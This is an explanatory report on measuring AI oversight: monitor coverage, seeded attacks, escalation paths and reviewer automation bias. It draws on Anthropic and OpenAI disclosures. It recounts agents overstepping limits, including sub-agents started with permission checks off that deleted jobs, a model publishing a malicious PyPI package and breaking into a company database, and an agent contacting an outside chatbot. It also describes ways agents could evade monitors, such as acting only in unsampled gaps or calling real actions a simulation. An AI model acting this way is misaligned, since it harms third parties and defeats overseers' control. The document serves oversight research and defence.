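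The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell which actions the monitor will read. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps. If an agent misbehaved only in those gaps, its misbehavior would never appear in the sample, however many times it tried. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output, even the most harmless-looking, a small random chance of review. At a low rate, this would add little work, and no type of activity would be certain to escape review, though it would do little to catch a single harmful act.

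Here too, the share reviewed depends on what is counted. According to the cybersecurity commentary, roughly half of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from agent scaffolds reach the prompt-reading monitor at some point, even though its highest sampling rate is 25%. This is probably because each prompt to an agent repeats much of the session so far, so sampling one late step exposes many earlier ones. No later prompt repeats the final step, so if that step does the damage, 25% is the more relevant figure.

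The same commentary places all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, where coverage was thinnest. This is unconfirmed and probably not true of every incident. The rating rose mainly because Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of that test when it published the report, which suggests they were outside the traffic that its internal monitor samples. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, places the reported incidents in third-party environments. Some of them came from tests whose transcripts Anthropic itself held, and the 0.2% figure could still be right for those.

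An incident that did not involve outside testers is better evidence of a serious gap. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The deletion corresponds to a high-stakes action in one of the unmonitored systems in the invented example.

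Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping permission checks. When Anthropic published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. In the 31 August post, it announced an expansion of monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, so the rates in the table are probably out of date for some traffic. Outsiders have had little chance to check the rates. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR using only the report, so they could not compare the rates with the company's logs.

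### Eleven months without biological filters

Sampling rates describe only the traffic that reaches a monitor. Anthropic's August report also disclosed a large amount of traffic that had never reached one of its most important safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models on these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that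 Anthropic plans for.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

A director who asked every month how many biological flags the classifiers had raised would have seen a normal total, all of it from other traffic. The total would not have dropped when the problem began, because the contractor platforms had contributed no flags since the safeguards launched. A separate count for those platforms would have been zero, but a working classifier also raises no flags when nobody asks for anything dangerous.

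A simple test would have told the two apart. Someone at Anthropic could have logged in as a contractor, sent a message that the classifier would certainly block if it were running on that account, and checked for a refusal and a log entry, neither of which would have appeared. The test had to use a contractor's account because the same message from an ordinary customer's account would have triggered the classifier and given false reassurance. Comparing totals would also have worked, because the platforms had handled millions of exchanges and the classifier's log had no entries for them.

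People were sending such messages all along. Some contractors and Anthropic staff used the platforms for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Their messages should have triggered flags, so a count of zero should have looked very odd, but only someone who compared the count with the red-teaming schedule would have noticed.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

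This is good evidence about the 62 but much weaker evidence about the red-teaming group. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%, or some 38 of the 378. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors, which made this group a natural place to hide. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges. That judgement about harm seems reasonable, but it relies on how people happened to use the platforms, because the safeguard was not working.

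Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first edition, came out while the gap was open. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and listed as one safeguard that staff manually vetted users exempt from the classifiers. In practice, tens of thousands of contractors were exempt without being vetted. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a possible source of risk, so they were missing from both the denominator and the log. It has since raised the February rating to "low". It also now considers other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely, The Next Web reported.

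### OpenAI's 0.1%

In March 2026 OpenAI stated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes gaps in the company's monitoring as of 21 July. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the monitoring with deep access. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards successful attempts, gradually changing how the model behaves.

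Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's figure was a share of the work that coding agents did inside the company. A reinforcement learning run is part of building a model, so it would fall outside that category even if the model spent the whole run writing code and executing commands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coding agents completed one million tasks in a month and models in training attempted nine million. Monitoring 99.9% of the coding agents' tasks and none of the training tasks would cover about 10% of the total.

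Leaving out training is a serious omission because a model may first learn to cheat or get around restrictions during training, and a company that spots this early can still change the training. The researchers also found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, so OpenAI may have been unable to examine some activity even in the categories it counted as covered.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), it says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The new denominator includes training and testing but leaves out less capable models. Focusing on the strongest models makes sense because they could probably do the most harm, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show how much activity by weaker models remains unmonitored.

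OpenAI's figure of 0.1% unmonitored and the 0.2% that Anthropic sampled of some traffic don't show that OpenAI watched its agents hundreds of times more closely. OpenAI gave one number for one broad category, while Anthropic's smallest numbers describe the traffic it considered least important to monitor. Anthropic's list looks worse but is more informative, because it shows where coverage is thin.

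### Inventories, test signals and separate figures

A company can't calculate what share of its AI systems' activity is reviewed without a complete list of what those systems do and where. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of test the transcripts covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

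Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed a set of transcripts involving internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

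The first scan covered everything on its list, but the list was incomplete. The second scan was deliberately broad. It found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have found any similar ones.

An inventory should therefore come from records that don't depend on the monitor, such as computing bills, access keys, staff and contractor accounts, and vendor contracts. For each system, it should show whether a monitor reads the activity, which exemptions apply and who approved them. Such an inventory would have listed the setting that switched off the biological classifiers and the 50,000 people it applied to. Anthropic has a similar plan, which it calls "eyes on everything". By the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research, it intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them.

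Even a complete inventory shows only what a monitor is supposed to read, not whether it is running. Staff can check that by sending a test signal, a harmless action that the monitor must flag, through every route on a fixed schedule. If no flag arrives within a set time, such as an hour, someone gets an alert. The test signal should come from each type of account, including exempt ones, and should follow the whole path to the log that reviewers read. Passing shows only that the monitor is switched on and connected. Testing whether it would detect a subtle attack requires seeded cases, which are realistic problems planted in the stream of work.

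With both in place, the invented company could replace its 99% with something like this:

| Where agents act | High-stakes actions this month | Examined | Latest test signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three code repositories | 200 | 200 | Flagged today |
| Customer database | 500 | 0 | No monitor to test |
| Release tool | 300 | 0 | No monitor to test |
| Contractors' accounts | Not yet counted | Unknown | No flag arrived |

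The fourth row, for contractors' accounts, is new. Staff had not considered that agents act in these accounts until they compared the access keys with the payroll, so none of the company's earlier figures included them.

If the company mislabels high-stakes actions as ordinary, it can hide a gap in review, just as an incomplete inventory does. The company can check for this by having someone carefully read a random sample of the actions it labelled ordinary. If 3 out of 1,000 are high-stakes, then the 999,000 "ordinary" actions probably include about 3,000 high-stakes ones, and the true total is around four times what the company thought.

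## Does monitoring catch serious problems, and do they reach someone who acts?

A monitor can examine a harmful action without anyone stopping it. In a typical arrangement, the monitor flags records that look suspicious, a filter discards flags that are probably false alarms, and a person reads the rest. The reader escalates worrying cases to someone with the authority to act, who then has to do so. A failure at any of these steps can leave the problem unaddressed.

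Suppose the invented company's agents take 1,000 harmful actions in a year.

| Step | Share that gets through | Harmful actions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor examines the action | 50% | 500 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 450 |
| The flag survives the filter and a person reads it | 70% | 315 |
| The reader escalates it and someone acts | 80% | 252 |

The company's monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions it examines, but the company deals with only about a quarter of all harmful actions (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.252). Raising that 90% to 99% would let the company deal with about 25 more of every 1,000 harmful actions. Extending the monitor from 50% to 80% of actions would add about 150, provided it worked equally well on the new traffic.

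### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the shares is valid only if the company measures each one on cases that got through all the earlier steps. Testing the steps separately is easier, but the product can then be badly wrong. Suppose the monitor flags half of a set of test cases, and reviewers who see the whole set recognise half of them as harmful. The product is 25%. But if both succeed on the same easy cases, the true figure is 50%. If the monitor flags only crude attacks and the reviewers recognise only subtle ones, it is zero.

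Assuming that backup safeguards fail independently makes a company look safer than it is. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were unrelated, but could miss 10% if they had the same blind spot. Shared blind spots are a concern when both monitors are similar language models reading the same text. A single fault can also disable several safeguards at once, as when one setting turned off both Anthropic's biological classifiers and their log.

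The best way around these problems is to send the same known cases through the whole process, starting with monitoring, and count how many reach someone who acts.

### GovAI's evaluation of offline monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their offline monitoring with synthetic attacks. These are transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned AI might take, such as sabotaging safety research. GovAI examined what the companies had published about these tests and concluded that outsiders can't use it to judge how well the monitoring works overall.

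Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts get past later filters to a human reader. Its figure corresponds to the 90% in the example above. An outsider who saw only that figure would not know that the next step loses 30% of what the monitor caught.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. AINews described the system as running on GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, and reviewing tens of millions of records of coding agents' work. GovAI objects that perfect agreement with employees means little if they notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 100 transcripts are harmful, and employees notice only the ten obvious ones. If the monitor flags those ten and nine of the 90 subtle ones, it catches everything employees flagged but only 19% of the harmful transcripts. OpenAI's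 figure is still useful because it indicates that the monitor doesn't miss what people easily see, which would be a serious failure, but it can't show much more than that.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
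4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

An outsider could use the first three figures to estimate how much harmful activity is escalated. The second and third figures are meaningful only if the company also follows the fifth recommendation. None of the five recommendations covers what happens after escalation, so a company could follow them all and still ignore every case its reviewers escalate.

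### Planting known problems

A synthetic attack is a type of seeded case. Because the company knows how many cases it planted, it can calculate the share its monitor caught. It can't calculate that share for real problems, since nobody knows how many the monitor missed.

The result is still only an estimate. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 seeded cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate on such cases runs from about 83% to 94%. Even that range assumes 100 different cases, and 100 rewordings of one trick are closer to a single case.

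To also test the human reviewers, the company has to put seeded cases into their ordinary queue without labels, because people look harder when they know they are being tested. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeded cases and step in if a manager is about to shut down a healthy system because of one.

Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding version, controlled experiments that they call oversight red-teaming. The company has an AI system attempt the subversion, rather than writing transcripts, inside a sealed copy of its working environment, for instance by sabotaging experiments or manipulating test results. It then reports the detection rate overall and for each type of task. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether an AI would cause trouble without being told to, and that its behaviour may not resemble anything that would come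 up in normal use. The AI may also behave differently in the sealed environment, which is less realistic. They add that organisations with good results might share them selectively, and that detailed breakdowns could reveal which attacks work.

Fixed seeded cases test only for problems someone has already thought of. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Running only the old seeded cases would probably have missed these vulnerabilities, however high the detection rate.

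Real incidents are more realistic test cases, but there are few of them. Anthropic ran several monitors on transcripts of the three break-ins by its models that it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. New offline monitors that read the model's written reasoning caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. In that incident, the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as causing no real harm.

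A score of two out of three gives the worst incident no extra weight. The two successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it announced the new monitors. A monitor's record on attacks its builders have never seen would be more informative.

Monitoring at the time of the incidents did worse. The earliest of the three happened in April, and the Office of Rep. Casar noted that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The Next Web wrote in September that the two companies had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. "Manual" is not quite accurate, because AI did most of the searching in Anthropic's audit, but people had to decide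 to run that audit.

### False alarms and the reviewers' time

Seeded cases measure how often a monitor misses problems, but not how often it flags harmless work. False alarms can matter just as much, because harmful transcripts are rare and people can read only a limited number of transcripts.

Suppose agents produce a million transcripts in a week, of which ten are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives nine true flags and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is real. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,009 would take 168 hours, or more than four reviewers working full time. Most reviewers would go days without seeing a real problem.

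Now suppose the staff have time to read only 50.

| Arrangement | True flags | False alarms | Harmful transcripts that staff read, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original monitor, with 50 flags picked at random | 9 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Stricter monitor: 70% detection, 0.005% false alarms | 7 | 50 | 6 |
| Original monitor plus a filter that drops 96% of false alarms and 10% of true flags | 8 | 40 | 8 |

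The stricter monitor has a lower detection rate, but people see about 14 times as many harmful transcripts when they use it. A company that reported only detection rates would appear to get worse at monitoring if it switched to the stricter monitor. Detection rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the number of flags that people can read.

Fifty is also roughly the number of agent records that Anthropic's staff read each week. According to the commentary on its report, a second-stage filter selects them. If the filter works like the one in the last row, staff see most of what the monitor caught, but if it drops real attacks along with the false alarms, the 50 records might contain none. Reading more records would help only if the filter had kept the real attacks. GovAI's second recommendation, to report how many synthetic attacks reach human review, is therefore probably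 the most useful of the five.

Some searches produce far too many flags for people to read. The first scan in Anthropic's widened search for incidents selected 9.2 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 850 working years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude do it. A model is unavoidable at that scale, but the result then depends on the model's judgement, and Anthropic's own tests had found that a monitor could be persuaded to overlook harm.

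### How good is the escalation?

A reader who recognises a serious problem still has to pass it on. Four measures together give a reasonable picture of how well problems are passed on. The figures are for one quarter at the invented company.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious cases escalated | Serious cases escalated ÷ serious cases that staff read | 16 of 20, or 80% |
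| Escalations that were warranted | Warranted escalations ÷ all escalations | 16 of 40, or 40% |
| Time to a decision-maker | Time from the flag until someone who can act opens the case | Half within 3 hours; the slowest took 9 days |
| Escalations leading to action | Warranted escalations that led to a correction ÷ all warranted escalations | 12 of 16, or 75% |

The company can know the denominator of 20 only for serious cases that it planted or that somebody discovered later, so it needs to plant cases here too.

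A figure near 100% would be more worrying than the 40% in the second row, even though 40% may look wasteful. It would suggest that reviewers escalate only the cases they are certain about. The company also has to decide who judges whether an escalation was warranted. If the manager whose launch was delayed makes that decision, the share will probably be low.

The average time to a decision-maker can hide the case that matters most, so the company should also report the slowest cases, including any still waiting. Breaking the time into stages also helps. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. Almost 90% of the delay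 came after the review began. Giving the reviewer the power to pause the run might have saved most of that time, while a faster monitor would have made little difference.

In an incident at Anthropic, by contrast, detection was slow and the response was fast. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several of the company's models. According to the commentary, they could access one of them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. A report would need both figures, because the response time alone would make this look like a success and the total time alone would hide how quickly staff acted once they knew.

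In the last row, "action" should mean that staff changed something, such as stopping an agent, reversing its work or removing a permission. Closing the ticket doesn't count. The target should not be 100%, because some warranted escalations may rightly lead to no change, for example if someone had already fixed the fault. But each of the four cases without action should have a written reason and a name next to it.

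### Why a count of escalations says little

Boards often see only the number of escalations. If it rises from 20 to 40, the agents may be behaving worse, or the company may have twice as many agents, a better monitor, more nervous reviewers, or one bug that has set off the same alarm 20 times. If it falls, the agents may have improved, the monitor may have stopped working, or reviewers may have learned that managers dislike hearing from them.

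The number of escalations can stay the same even as harmful actions increase and oversight weakens. Suppose the agents take 100 harmful actions in January and the company's safeguards bring a quarter of them to a decision-maker, which makes 25 escalations. In June the agents take 200 harmful actions, but the reviewers are overloaded and only one in eight reaches a decision-maker, so there are still 25 escalations.

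Seeded cases can separate the two explanations. If a quarter of the seeded cases reached a decision-maker in January, then 25 real escalations that month suggest about 100 harmful actions (25 ÷ 0.25). If only an eighth did in June, 25 real escalations suggest about 200 (25 ÷ 0.125). The estimate counts only warranted escalations of real cases, and its accuracy depends on how closely the seeded cases resemble real ones. If real cases are harder to spot, the true numbers are higher in both months, but the trend may still be right if the difference in difficulty has not changed.

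### Looking back at defects

A company can also find out what its safeguards missed by tracking defects that turn up later, which Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The company records how much review each piece of AI-generated work received, then calculates the defect rate at each level of review. If the defect rate rises at the same level of review, the work probably needs more oversight than before. Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, because staff have to tag the work and trace defects back to it.

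Defect rates can mislead when they are used to compare levels of review. Suppose 4% of the changes that engineers read line by line turn out to be defective, against 2% of those that only an AI tool checked. This could happen even if careful reading helps, because the company probably sends its most difficult changes to the engineers, and people may also look harder for faults in important code afterwards. A fairer test would randomly assign changes of similar difficulty to one level of review or the other, but few managers would agree to give some changes less review at random where a defect could be dangerous.

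Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) also object, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that the oversight red-teaming Chan and colleagues describe mainly tests automated systems and shows little about whether the people involved understand the work.

### How many cases to check

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits instead. An independent auditor picks a piece of research work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting like a thesis defence. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it until someone can.

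Auditors can't do this for everything, so they need to know how many audits are enough. The previous section's formula for sampling agents' actions also applies here. If a share p of all the work would fail an audit, n randomly chosen audits have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one failure.

Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate the number of audits needed:

| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
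| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget that gives good confidence of detecting a failure rate of 25%. That is true, but a company where nobody understands a quarter of the research already has a serious problem. If all 17 audits found no failures, the rule of three from the first section puts the upper limit for the failure rate at about 3/17, or 18% (the exact figure is 16%, because the rule slightly overestimates the limit for small samples). Roughly one piece of work in six could therefore still be poorly understood. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 audits without a failure.

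Random checks are impractical for finding very rare problems. If ten transcripts in a million are harmful, staff would have to read about 300,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 50 a week, that would take 115 years. A company therefore has to use a monitor or other warning signs to choose which transcripts people read. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want auditors to follow warning signs when failures are uncommon. They would still choose some audits at random, because audits of suspicious-looking work can't show how common failures are overall.

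The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If the true failure rate is 25% but auditors notice only 60% of failures, they detect failures at a rate of 15% and need 29 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful, since people on the same team share habits, tools and deadlines. Suppose a company has ten teams of equal size, and one of them no longer understands any of its work. The overall failure rate is 10%, so by the table 22 audits should have a 90% chance of finding the problem. But if the auditors save time by taking all 22 from two randomly chosen teams, the chance is 20%. Ten audits, one from each team, would be certain to find it.

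## Do human reviewers exercise judgement or approve by habit?

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person who reads something and decides whether to accept it. If that person approves everything out of habit, the company pays for human review without getting the protection. Even experts are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this experiment and a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on descriptions of patients. The clinicians chose less accurately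 when a wrong AI recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

A larger experiment tested people who supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

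Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, which uses a language model to approve or block actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

That drop looks like a habit forming. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so real users probably do better, though it's unclear by how much. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. A week later, it made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans.

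### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Companies often judge human review by the override rate, the share of an AI system's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, an override rate of 3%. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users approve reflexively. They may well do so, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are able to object. But plans are easier to disagree with, since a user might reject one just to change a detail.

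The override rate also leaves out decisions that never reach a person. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Even when every decision reaches a reviewer, the override rate can be uninformative. Suppose an AI system at the invented company makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each receive all 1,000 and override 50. Ana picks hers at random because her manager complained that she never objected. About 5% of her overrides, or 2 or 3, will fall on errors by chance. Ben reads the recommendations and catches 40 of the errors.

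Ana and Ben both have an override rate of 5%. But Ben leaves 10 errors in place and reverses 10 good recommendations, so 20 of the final decisions are wrong. Ana leaves 47 or 48 errors and adds about as many, so about 95 are wrong, which is more than if the company had no reviewer.

### Skill and willingness to object

A reviewer can miss errors because they can't recognise them or because they are reluctant to object. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer overrides. Skill is then

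d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.64 for 5%. A d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct recommendations overridden, of 950 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
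| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.1% | 3.1 |
| Chloe | 26 | 25 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| David | 300 | 25 | 275 | 50% | 29% | 0.6 |

Chloe and David each catch half of the errors, but they need different help. Chloe recognises errors as well as Ben does, but objects only when she is almost certain. More training would do little for her, while a manager who tolerated occasional mistaken objections might help a lot. David objects freely but recognises errors poorly, so he needs training or better information.

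There are real cases like Chloe's. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the formal power to stop faulty notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many processed them without proper review.

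A low d′ doesn't always mean poor skill, because reviewers may have different aims from whoever decides what counts as an error. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one without that aim, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If "error" meant a discriminatory recommendation, they might have a d′ close to zero even if they could see the discrimination.

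A company can calculate d′ only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, which in practice means using seeded cases. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few errors. Ben's hit rate of 80% comes from 50 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If a reviewer sees only five planted errors a year, the company can probably draw conclusions only about the whole team.

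Anthropic's experiment gives the testers' hit rate but not their false-alarm rate, and the right remedy for their misses depends on both. If they also refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 0.8, which means they were poor at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. If they refused only 0.1%, it was about 2, and reluctance to interrupt the work would explain more of the misses.

More is known about the automated check, because Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often it blocked both dangerous and harmless actions. A fast filter blocked about 93% of dangerous actions but also 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage then re-examined the flagged actions, and the two stages together blocked 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. The second stage made the check worse if judged only by the share of dangerous actions blocked,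 but it raised d′, which measures how well the check distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones, from about 2.9 to 3.6. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 83% comes from only 52 real actions.

### Time per decision and agreement

Review time is easy to record, and a very short time can rule out careful review, since nobody can read a 600-line change in 15 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. The EDPS points out that the time needed depends on the decision. Confirming that a photo shows someone driving is quick, but judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. A company could therefore set a minimum plausible time for each type of decision and count the decisions that fall below it. It could also check whether reviewers slow down for difficult cases. If they spend as long on a spelling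 correction as on a change to who can access customer data, they are probably not reading either closely.

Another common indicator is how often two reviewers agree. If each of them approves 95% of cases at random, they will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

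With 95% observed agreement, kappa is about 0.47, which is much less impressive. But kappa doesn't distinguish shared judgement from shared deference to the AI system. Two reviewers who always copy the system's answers will have a kappa of 1, as long as those answers vary. One way to detect deference is to have reviewers record their own answers for a random sample of cases before they see the system's.

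### Does the reviewer improve the result?

A more direct approach is to measure the AI system's performance with and without human oversight. A working group on evaluation proposed this at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar produced both the framework by Gaube and colleagues and a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The working group also suggested measuring overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, how well their tools help them detect problems, and how quickly their interventions resolve them. It didn't set pass marks, and another group at the seminar noted that deciding how much oversight is sufficient requires a value judgement.

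Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. People can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of the third. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. People might contribute more if they saw only the few commands that the automated check flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

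The European Data Protection Supervisor calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Drawing on earlier research, it says overseers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. An audit can check the first two fairly easily, but the other two are harder because a written policy may encourage overrides while managers punish them.

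### Code review on GitHub

In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there are, so researchers look for signs that reviewers paid attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects run by 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and comment on each other's changes. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their monthly totals.

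| | Early 2024, no AI use detected | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Among changes with no detected AI use, another person reviewed about 80% throughout, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. The rate for AI-assisted changes was 36% of that same level. A manager who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the drop in comments.

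However, most of the fall in comments per line comes from larger changes. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the average change grew by 65%. AI-assisted changes received as many comments each as the others, so their lower rate per line is due to their length. This is only partly reassuring, because reviewers can miss errors in more places in a longer change, but it weakens the idea that they approve AI-written code without scrutiny.

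The share of changes reviewed by people fell most among 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation tools. It fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so much of the drop seems to come from projects that joined later. The 42 accounts also contributed a growing share of all changes. Across all types of change, the share reviewed fell from 76% to 68%.

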